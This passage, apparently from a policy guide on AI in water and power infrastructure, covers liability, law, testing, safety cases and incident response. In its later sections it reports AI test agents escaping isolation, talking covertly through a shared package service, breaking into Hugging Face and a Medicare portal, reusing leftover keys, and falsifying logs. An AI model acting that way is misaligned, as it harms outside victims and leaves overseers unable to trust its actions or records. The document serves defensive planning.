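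The other problem is paying for the work. Suppose replacing the old controller and separating the networks costs £400,000. A waterworks with 8,000 households would have to charge each of them £50, or £5 a year for ten years before interest. A utility with 800,000 households could do the same work for 50p each. If a regulator sets water prices, the waterworks also needs its approval to raise them, so the regulator belongs in the "who can pay" column.

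Small utilities often fill such gaps through a security contractor. TechInformed points out that OpenAI's plan to reach these utilities through intermediaries shifts more of the oversight risk onto the intermediaries. The waterworks should therefore add the contractor to the table and ask what happens if an attacker gets into the contractor's remote-access tools.

### Developers first

The developer creates the model's capabilities, knows the model best, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. If 5,000 utilities each had to test the same model for hidden weaknesses, they would repeat the same work, and most would lack the skill to do it well. It is also arguably fair to hold the developer responsible, since it profits from the model, and a company that has to pay for accidents will try harder to prevent them.

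During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and research. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the large AI companies neglected basic precautions in incidents like this one and failed to detect most of them until long afterwards. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* similarly argues that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

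Aviation also places responsibility first on the manufacturer, which must show that a design is safe before an airline can carry passengers in it. But the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting the company that knows most about a design do much of the checking. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The airlines could not have fixed the design, which supports putting the developer first, but Boeing's knowledge was not enough to protect passengers without an independent check.

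Developers also know much less than Boeing did about how customers will use their product. Boeing knew the kinds of route its airliners would fly, while a general-purpose model may write a birthday poem for one user and advise a control room for another. Developers can't control what a criminal does with a downloaded model either. Even AI as Normal Technology, which supports holding companies liable, argues that neither better-behaved models nor tighter control of agents will stop malicious users, so society also needs defences further downstream.

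### Operators first

A model that is harmless when drafting letters becomes dangerous when it can reach a water plant's chlorine controller. Only the operator knows how long water stays in the tank, whether the pump can deliver a harmful dose and who is on duty at night. The operator's layers of protection also protect against honest mistakes and any attacker, whichever model is used. Responsibility is easier to enforce when it rests with the operator, because the public has one organisation to hold to account.

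Nuclear power follows this principle more strictly than any other industry. International safety principles give the prime responsibility to the organisation that runs the plant. The main international conventions on nuclear liability also make the operator alone liable to victims, with few exceptions, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims can therefore claim without first working out which of several hundred suppliers made the mistake. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security.

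This arrangement depends on conditions that a small utility can't meet. A reactor operator has a large engineering staff, detailed knowledge of its plant's design and a licence it can lose. The waterworks has two people in the control room and can't look inside the model it uses. If it alone were liable, victims could sue only an organisation with little money, and the developer would have less reason to be careful. The grid company comes closer, but it too would need far more information from its suppliers than most software contracts provide.

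The case for placing primary responsibility on operators is most convincing for the last layers of physical protection, such as pump limits and interlocks. Only operators can install these, and a developer's failure does not excuse an operator that left them out.

### Each party for what it controls

The US Department of Homeland Security's voluntary framework of November 2024 divides responsibility among five roles: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. It also covers five areas of work: securing the environment, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying safely, and monitoring performance and impact.

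The law firm Morrison Foerster gives examples of the framework's recommendations. Cloud providers should check the hardware and software in their supply chains. Developers should look for weaknesses and possible failures in their models, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. Operators should protect their AI systems with strong cybersecurity and give the public meaningful information about how they use AI.

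OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, divides the work along similar lines but proposes that governments make it compulsory. Developers, inference providers (companies that host and run models), deployers (companies that offer models or AI applications to users) and users would each have to secure the systems they control. The blueprint also calls for public investment in cyber defence and stronger public institutions.

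The principle is attractive because it matches duties to abilities, so a developer doesn't have to inspect pumps and a waterworks doesn't have to study a model's internal workings. It also includes the inference provider, which both tables above omit. A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model can still monitor and suspend users, though the original developer can't.

However, harm can still occur when each party has secured its own system. In the grid case, the model may resist hidden instructions, the host's servers may be safe, the vendor's software may have no known flaw and the company's network may be well protected. The assistant can still repeat a false figure from a document that an outsider altered at the publisher. The weakness is in how the parties' systems connect, and no party controls all of the connections.

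In August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in North America. Each electricity company ran its own part of the grid. An alarm program in an Ohio utility's control room had stopped working without the staff noticing, and the regional coordinator lacked the data it needed to see the danger. Reliability standards were voluntary. Congress provided for mandatory ones in 2005, and the industry now has a register of which organisation performs which function, along with coordinators who can watch a wide area and order others to act. Dividing responsibility by control seems to work much better with both a register and a coordinator, and AI in infrastructure has neither.

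#### Where the DHS framework stands now

DHS developed the framework in consultation with an advisory board it had created in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but CISA still listed the framework on its *Partner AI Publications* page in September 2025. The framework has never been binding. An operator can use it as a checklist, but can't rely on it in a dispute with a supplier unless their contract adopts it.

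### The state first

A town of 8,000 households can't be expected to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, any more than it is expected to maintain its own air defence, and its water supply matters to the whole state. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, drawing on Estonia's experience since the 2007 cyberattacks. They believe that most countries now face more attacks than they can repel, so a government should decide which services must not fail and raise everyone's security through enforceable standards. Only a state can set rules for everybody, pay for those who can't afford to comply and punish attackers.

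OpenAI's open letter of August 2026 also asks governments to pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act. Part of this is already US policy. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is meant to bring defensive AI to local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

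Governments often struggle to carry out their role as regulators. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and water industry associations challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. The associations' members would have had to pay for much of the work. If operators neglect security because they lack money, a mandate without funding can fail for the same reason.

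The state can also act secretly or abruptly. The June order asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the framework for these voluntary reviews by early August but had not published it in September. Neither side has to disclose the results or whether a company took part, so an operator can't treat a government review as evidence that a model is safe for its plant.

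De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wants published thresholds and deadlines. She points to export controls, under which companies can read the limits that apply to them while the government's test methods stay secret. She also cites an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. For a utility that relied on one of those models, the government would have caused the outage, so a plan for working without the assistant has to cover government orders too.

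### Where the positions part

The four positions disagree partly about facts and partly about who should bear the cost.

| Question | Developers first | Operators first | Each for what it controls | State first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can someone prevent most harm? | In the model, before release | At the plant | At several points | Through common rules and support |
| Can the necessary knowledge move? | Plants are too varied for developers' help to replace local work, but model knowledge rarely leaves the developer | Suppliers can tell operators enough | Each party needs only its own part | Public experts can collect it |
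| Who pays for a small utility? | Developers, through liability and higher prices | Its customers | Each party pays for its own part | Taxpayers |
| What if nobody controls the hazard? | It remains | The plant has to withstand it | It remains unless someone coordinates | The state takes it on |

The evidence supports different answers to the first question for the two routes. A developer's mistake let agents into Hugging Face, and no utility could have prevented that. The pump limit protects against an outsider with a downloaded model far more than anything the original developer can still do. People who expect mainly accidents with closed models will therefore tend to assign more responsibility to developers, while those who expect mainly attacks with open models will tend to assign more to operators and the state.

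The best starting point is to assign each duty to the party that controls the relevant part of the system, provided that the state appoints a coordinator and pays for the protections small utilities need but can't afford. The operator should remain responsible for the last physical layer of protection, whatever developers and regulators do. The electricity industry works in much the same way, except that its regulators have much less power over software suppliers than over grid companies.

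### When companies propose their own rules

In September 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to pass rules that would bind OpenAI itself, requiring testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Its earlier plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), would build a national framework on the states' frontier safety laws and make CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, the main federal institution for frontier safety.

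These proposals would also suit OpenAI in some ways. One national framework is cheaper to follow than many state laws. OpenAI sells cyber models to defenders, so public money for AI-based defence could become revenue. And if users have to secure what they control, some of the responsibility for an accident moves from the developer to its customers. However, OpenAI wants the frontier requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to start-ups, which makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to keep smaller rivals out.

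Other participants have interests too. The board that DHS consulted included the heads of technology and infrastructure companies alongside members of civil society. Water associations opposed inspections that would have cost their members money. A government that reviews models in secret avoids criticism of its standards. Asking which duty a proposal leaves out is more useful than looking for an author without an interest. For example, a developer's plan that omitted warning utilities of a suspected attack would leave open the biggest gap in the waterworks' table.

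### What the law requires

No law covers the whole of either table. The main ones bind different parties, and some of their duties haven't started yet.

| Law or standard | Who it binds | Main duties relevant here | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Documentation; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction and security | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suppliers and operators of AI that serves as a safety component in infrastructure | Risk management, logs and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
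| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators | Security measures, including for suppliers | National laws were due in October 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Secure design and repair of flaws | 11 December 2027 for most duties |
| US grid security standards | Grid companies | Security controls and a plan for supplier risks | In force |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | A risk assessment and an emergency plan | In force |
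| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |

#### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. A vendor that builds a grid assistant on such a model can therefore ask for this information, but the grid company may have to get it through the vendor. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for models with systemic risk, shows how a hypothetical developer might write down its commitments. An operator can compare its supplier's document with this example.

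The EU has deferred its rules for AI in infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The rules cover AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other services. An assistant that only gives advice might not count as a safety component, even though an engineer who followed its advice could cause a blackout.

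An operator can also become the legal provider of a system without meaning to. If the grid company uses a general assistant as a safety component, it can count as the provider under the AI Act and take on the heavier duties that would otherwise fall on the vendor. The company should check this before it puts the assistant to a new use.

NIS2 requires operators to manage the security of their suppliers and senior managers to approve and oversee the measures. It generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover, unless a government has included them for a special reason such as their importance. A small waterworks may therefore be exempt, even though NIS2 covers the water sector. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to handle flaws throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. Its main duties apply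 to new products and substantially modified ones, so it won't require anyone to repair a waterworks' 25-year-old controller.

#### The United States

The grid security standards require a grid company to plan how it will learn about suppliers' incidents and flaws. They bind only the company, and they leave the contract terms to the company and its supplier. A company can comply by asking for a clause that requires the supplier to warn it, and recording that the supplier refused. The water law is even weaker, because it requires a utility to assess its risks but sets no minimum cybersecurity standard.

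States including New York, Illinois and California have focused on regulating developers. New York's law covers large developers and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. It doesn't give utilities a right to technical information about the models they use. De Mooy describes a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would require transparency, security testing and independent audits of frontier systems.

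The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Operators may still find it useful, because they can ask a signatory to put the same promises into a contract.

#### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

One proposal is to designate AI as critical infrastructure in its own right. In the United States, this could give it a lead federal agency and a recognised channel for sharing information about threats, like the existing 16 sectors. That agency could track which utilities rely on the same model. The designation would also reflect the fact that a hospital or a grid company can depend on an AI service as it depends on a telephone network.

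The label alone would create few duties, though, and it could help AI companies claim public money or priority for electricity without accepting stricter rules in return. "AI" also covers everything from a frontier model to a spam filter. A narrower version would designate only the AI services whose loss would stop an essential service, which fits Raieste and colleagues' advice to decide first what must not fail. The EU's NIS2 already covers many cloud and data-centre providers, so European regulators could start with the providers that host those AI services.

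### Contracts and liability

Where the law doesn't settle who is responsible, the contract does, and the supplier usually writes it. Software terms often limit the supplier's liability to the past year's fees and exclude indirect losses. Some also forbid using the software where a failure could injure someone. Suppose the grid company pays £60,000 a year for its assistant and a blackout costs £30 million. Under such a limit, the supplier would owe at most 0.2% of the loss, even if its mistake was the only cause.

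The supplier has a reasonable argument for the limit. It can't charge £60,000 and insure every customer against a £30 million loss, especially when it has no say over how their control rooms work. The grid company will do better by asking for higher limits on a few failures that the supplier controls completely:

- It changes the model without the agreed notice.
- It fails to warn the control room about a suspected compromise.
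- It leaves a known flaw in its own software unrepaired after an agreed date.
- It keeps or shares plant data against the contract.

The waterworks has less bargaining power, but several utilities can negotiate together, or a regulator can publish standard clauses that suppliers must accept to sell to the sector. Each party's insurance should cover the duties it has accepted, since a promise to pay £5 million is worth little from a vendor with £200,000 in the bank.

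The people harmed haven't signed any of these contracts. In the United States, utilities' terms of service often protect them from claims for outages unless they were grossly negligent. If the AI vendor has also limited its liability, a shop that loses its frozen stock in a blackout may recover nothing from either company. Neither company then bears the full cost of the blackout, so both have too little reason to prevent it.

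EU law gives injured people somewhat more protection. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who falls ill because of defective dosing software could claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, and a contract can't take that right away. The victim must still show that the software was defective and caused the illness, which could be difficult if the waterworks kept no record of the AI's recommendations. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so the grid company would have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of a burnt-out transformer.

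## Testing the layers and responding when they fail

The grid company's contract can state who maintains the origin check and who must phone whom, but the company still has to test whether the check works and whether anyone will answer the phone.

### Testing a single layer

The earlier estimate gave the grid company's interlock a 5% chance of failing. Engineers can check that figure by sending dangerous commands to the interlock on a test bench and counting how many it lets through. If it refuses them all, the value of the result depends on the number of tests. An interlock that fails 5% of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about 60% of the time, but it would pass 59 in a row less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, to support a failure probability of p with 95% confidence, a layer must pass about

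n ≈ 3/p

tests without a failure. That means 60 tests for a figure of 5% and 30 for a figure of 10%. A claim that a layer fails once in 10,000 uses would need 30,000, so an operator should be sceptical of such claims for anything complicated.

The commands have to vary, because sending the same one 60 times tests only that command. The company should also give a skilled tester a few days to look for a command that gets through.

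The company also needs to test its people, which it can do by mixing wrong recommendations into training simulator sessions and recording how many the second engineer approves. If engineers approve four out of ten, the best estimate of their approval rate for wrong recommendations is 40%, twice the figure assumed earlier, though after only ten trials the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. Managers shouldn't use the results to discipline anyone, or engineers will start rejecting everything.

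### Testing the whole chain

Layers that pass their own tests can still fail together. To check for this, the company can put an altered document into a copy of the assistant's library and follow it through to a simulated grid. If the origin check rejects the document, the test ends without reaching the other layers. The testers should repeat the test with the origin check switched off, then with the second engineer's approval already given, and so on for each later layer. They should also run it with a stolen administrator account and with night-shift staffing.

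Test results go out of date as a system changes. In its report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap, and recommends continuous testing with AI agents. A plant can't allow agents to attack live equipment, but it can repeat the chain test on a copy after each new model version or connection. The waterworks should also run the test a few months before its yearly shutdown, while there is still time to order parts.

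### Exercises that include the developer

Control room staff can practise disconnecting the assistant without outside help, but they need information from other organisations to find out what went wrong. The vendor knows whether other customers have received the same advice, and the developer knows whether the model has changed. A full exercise should include both, as well as a neighbouring grid company and the regulator.

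Suppose the exercise starts at two in the morning, when the assistant recommends the same odd switching action twice. The organisers time how long staff take to disconnect the assistant, reach someone at the vendor who can act, and find the document the advice was based on. They can add complications, such as a duty engineer who doesn't answer or a vendor who insists that everything is normal. Afterwards the company fixes the slowest step and runs that part again.

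GridEx, the large security exercise that North America's electricity industry holds every two years, could include the failure of a shared AI assistant. A small waterworks probably can't get a frontier developer to attend its own exercise, but it can ask its sector body to arrange a joint one for many utilities, or send its supplier's emergency contact a test message at the weekend and time the reply.

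### The breach of Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 were unplanned tests of real layers. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the cyberattack safeguards that its customers' versions have. The remaining layers included an isolated environment for each agent, limits on outgoing network traffic, and security monitoring. But all the agents could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, which became the common weakness. Agents used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet, even though the network limits had blocked a direct attempt. They then broke into Hugging Face using exposed login details they had found.

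METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table lists the main warnings from OpenAI's account, including the one that led it to stop the tests.

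| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the package service | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
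| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The July repair closed the gap that agents had used, but the incident response managers didn't yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. The delay on 19 July was also harmful. Less than three hours after that alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these belonged to the monitoring tool.

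Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts security alerts connected the signals. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last action came on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents had first obtained data from Hugging Face's production servers about 58 hours earlier. Much of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

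On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had likely been involved. The companies made the connection partly because login details in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI says it now puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk tests and is extending automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Meeting both targets on 19 July would have stopped the tests before the agents read the stored secrets. An hour would still be far too long for the waterworks' overheating pump. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But the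 company already knew what to look for, so this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of incident.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal's own security measures failed to stop it. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the government said the agent didn't access anyone's individual medical data. It isn't clear whether another layer protected those records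 or the portal didn't hold them.

The published timeline includes no alarm at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then emailed the agency's public address for reporting security flaws, which the agency's security team checked only once a day.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
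| From the break-in until OpenAI linked it to its agents | 9 days | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the victim | Same day | 30 days |
| From the message until the victim's security team saw it | Already in contact | Almost 36 hours |
| From the message until the Prime Minister's office knew | Not applicable | 9 days |

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI apologised and promised to notify victims immediately, even if it has only partial information. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that an alarm now sounds if a model in testing uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that OpenAI told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That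 is much faster than the 84 days in the Medicare case, but wrongly dosed water could reach the waterworks' customers in five hours.

The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Information Age expects the incident to strengthen the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

### What the two cases mean for a plant

In both cases, the agents broke into web services and cloud servers, where a program can usually try many commands without damaging anything. Neither case involved a power grid, a water plant or any other physical process, so they don't show whether the same agents could operate an old chlorine controller.

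They also don't show how often a customer's assistant would behave this way. OpenAI reports that, in its own preliminary tests, using the instructions and supporting software of its public coding product could reduce attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the rate under its lighter test instructions.

The cases add a route to harm that the earlier tables left out. A developer's test agent can break into an organisation, even one that uses no AI and has no enemies. It could also break into the waterworks' customer website, although the separation between office and plant networks should keep the damage away from the chlorine line.

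In both cases, agents kept looking for another way after failing to get something they needed. The test that led to the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An operator can check its assistant for this behaviour by giving it a job it can't finish, such as a forecast based on a disconnected sensor. The assistant should report the problem, and its logs should show no attempt to get the data elsewhere.

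### What an outside audit can establish

METR tests frontier models and studies their behaviour. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They had planned to stay two days, but the first set of data was incomplete. They returned twice and substantially revised their findings, so a single short visit would have produced much less reliable results.

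METR's agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says the redactions took out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

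According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A utility can't arrange that access, but when a supplier shows it an audit report, it can ask who chose the questions, what the auditors were allowed to see, which version they tested and whether they checked the fixes. METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

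### A safety case for the grid assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to explain why its installation is safe, and the regulator can challenge the explanation.

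The grid company's main claim might be that for the next 12 months, the assistant may advise the control room on switching, because no single wrong recommendation can cause a blackout. Thapa and colleagues describe a trustworthy AI-supported process as one that stays bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable under realistic conditions, including missing data and emergencies. The company's supporting claims can be that its process has each of these four properties.

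| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded: the assistant can't operate switches, and the interlock refuses dangerous actions | Attempts to reach the controls from the assistant's account; 60 varied interlock tests | A new tool or connection; any interlock failure |
| Observable: engineers notice wrong advice in time | Simulator trials by day and at night | Engineers approve more than 20% of wrong recommendations |
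| Auditable: staff can find out what led to a recommendation | Reconstruction of ten past recommendations, chosen at random | Staff can't reconstruct one of them |
| Recoverable: the control room can work without the assistant | A full shift without it every three months | A failed exercise or a cut in staff |

The second claim is the weakest because it depends on tired people, so the argument also needs the interlock. The company has to show that the people and the interlock wouldn't fail for the same reason.

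Critics object that safety cases can create false confidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger.

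OpenAI could have written a plausible safety case for its tests on 7 July. It had isolated the agents, limited their network access, installed monitoring and just repaired a known flaw, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

The grid company can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument, and by stopping the use as soon as a condition in the last column occurs. These steps won't help with a hazard that neither the writers nor the reviewer thought of, so the company also needs a plan for when the safety case turns out to be wrong.

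### What to do when a layer fails

Thapa and colleagues say that infrastructure needs incident playbooks written specifically for AI. The steps below would suit the grid company's assistant. An operator whose AI directly controls equipment should switch to the fallback first, so that the equipment doesn't keep following the AI's last command.

1. Isolate the AI system. The control room disconnects the assistant from its data and users, then cancels its logins. Staff leave the machine running where they safely can, because switching it off may destroy evidence. They also look for other copies and replace any password or key the AI could have read. At OpenAI, agents from another model used keys left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access, and staff found the last running copy of the main model's family ten days after the alert.
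2. Move to manual operation. Staff use the practised fallback, call in extra people and warn neighbouring grids. They check recent switching decisions against live measurements, since some may have relied on bad advice.
3. Preserve the logs. The company copies the assistant's questions, answers, documents, tool use and version to storage that the AI can't reach. It also asks the vendor and developer to keep their records.
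4. Contact the vendor and developer. The company gives the model version, the times and an example of the bad advice. It asks whether other customers are affected, but doesn't wait for an answer before acting.
5. Notify the authorities and anyone else at risk. The first report can be incomplete.
6. Restore the service. Staff return to a version and document library that they have checked, repeat the test for the layer that failed, and start with read-only use. A named manager approves each wider use.
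7. Review what happened. The company examines why each layer failed or held, then updates its routes to harm and its safety case.

An AI can make its own logs unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it studied, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases METR saw were small tests, but it might have missed better-hidden ones. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or logs, but either way an operator should keep a separate record of commands at the gateway.

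Organisations also have to keep their logs long enough. If Services Australia had deleted its logs after 60 days, the logs from the day of the breach would have been gone by the time OpenAI's email arrived. Since OpenAI's review goes back about 11 months, keeping logs for at least a year seems sensible. Logs should also use one time zone, because the Medicare breach happened on 18 June in the United States but 19 June in Australia.

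The response team may need AI to analyse the incident. Hugging Face had over 17,000 recorded events to examine, but the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the work in hours rather than the usual days. A utility or its contractor should arrange a suitable model before an incident, either through a developer's programme for vetted defenders or on its own computers.

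OpenAI's return to testing two days after it found the compromised package service shows the danger of restoring a service too soon.

### Who must report, and how soon

The deadlines depend on the country, the sector and the kind of incident. Most start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or decides that it qualifies.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators it covers, after a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
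| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers, about exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours |
| UK NIS Regulations 2018 | Operators above a size threshold | 72 hours |
| US grid security standards | Grid companies | 1 hour after deciding that a cyber incident is reportable |
| Australia's critical infrastructure law | Operators of listed assets | 12 hours for a significant impact, 72 hours for a lesser one |
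| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |

The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice for those models sets a deadline of two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A 2022 US law requires infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but this duty depends on a final rule from CISA, so operators should check whether that rule is in force.

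These rules leave gaps on both routes. The waterworks falls below the UK threshold for drinking water, which is 200,000 people, though other rules still require it to report unsafe water. If an engineer at the grid company rejects a dangerous recommendation in time, the company probably doesn't have to report it, even though other users of the same assistant would benefit from knowing. Under California's law, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Medicare might not qualify.

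Developers' reports under these AI laws go mainly to the authorities, which may not pass on a warning in time. A plant therefore still needs the contract clause that makes the supplier warn it directly. It should also give its suppliers and sector body a contact address that someone monitors day and night.

Operators can also be slow to report breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 cases, or 71%, the agency took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it. A legal duty to report doesn't ensure prompt reporting unless someone in the organisation has the time and authority to do it.

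Reporting an incident doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the cause, and outsiders often can't tell whether it has been fixed. OpenAI lists many changes after the Hugging Face breach, but describes some as still in development. A customer can ask for a completion date and a test result for each change that affects its service. The grid company should record the same details for its own repairs, and close an incident only after the layer that failed has passed a new test.
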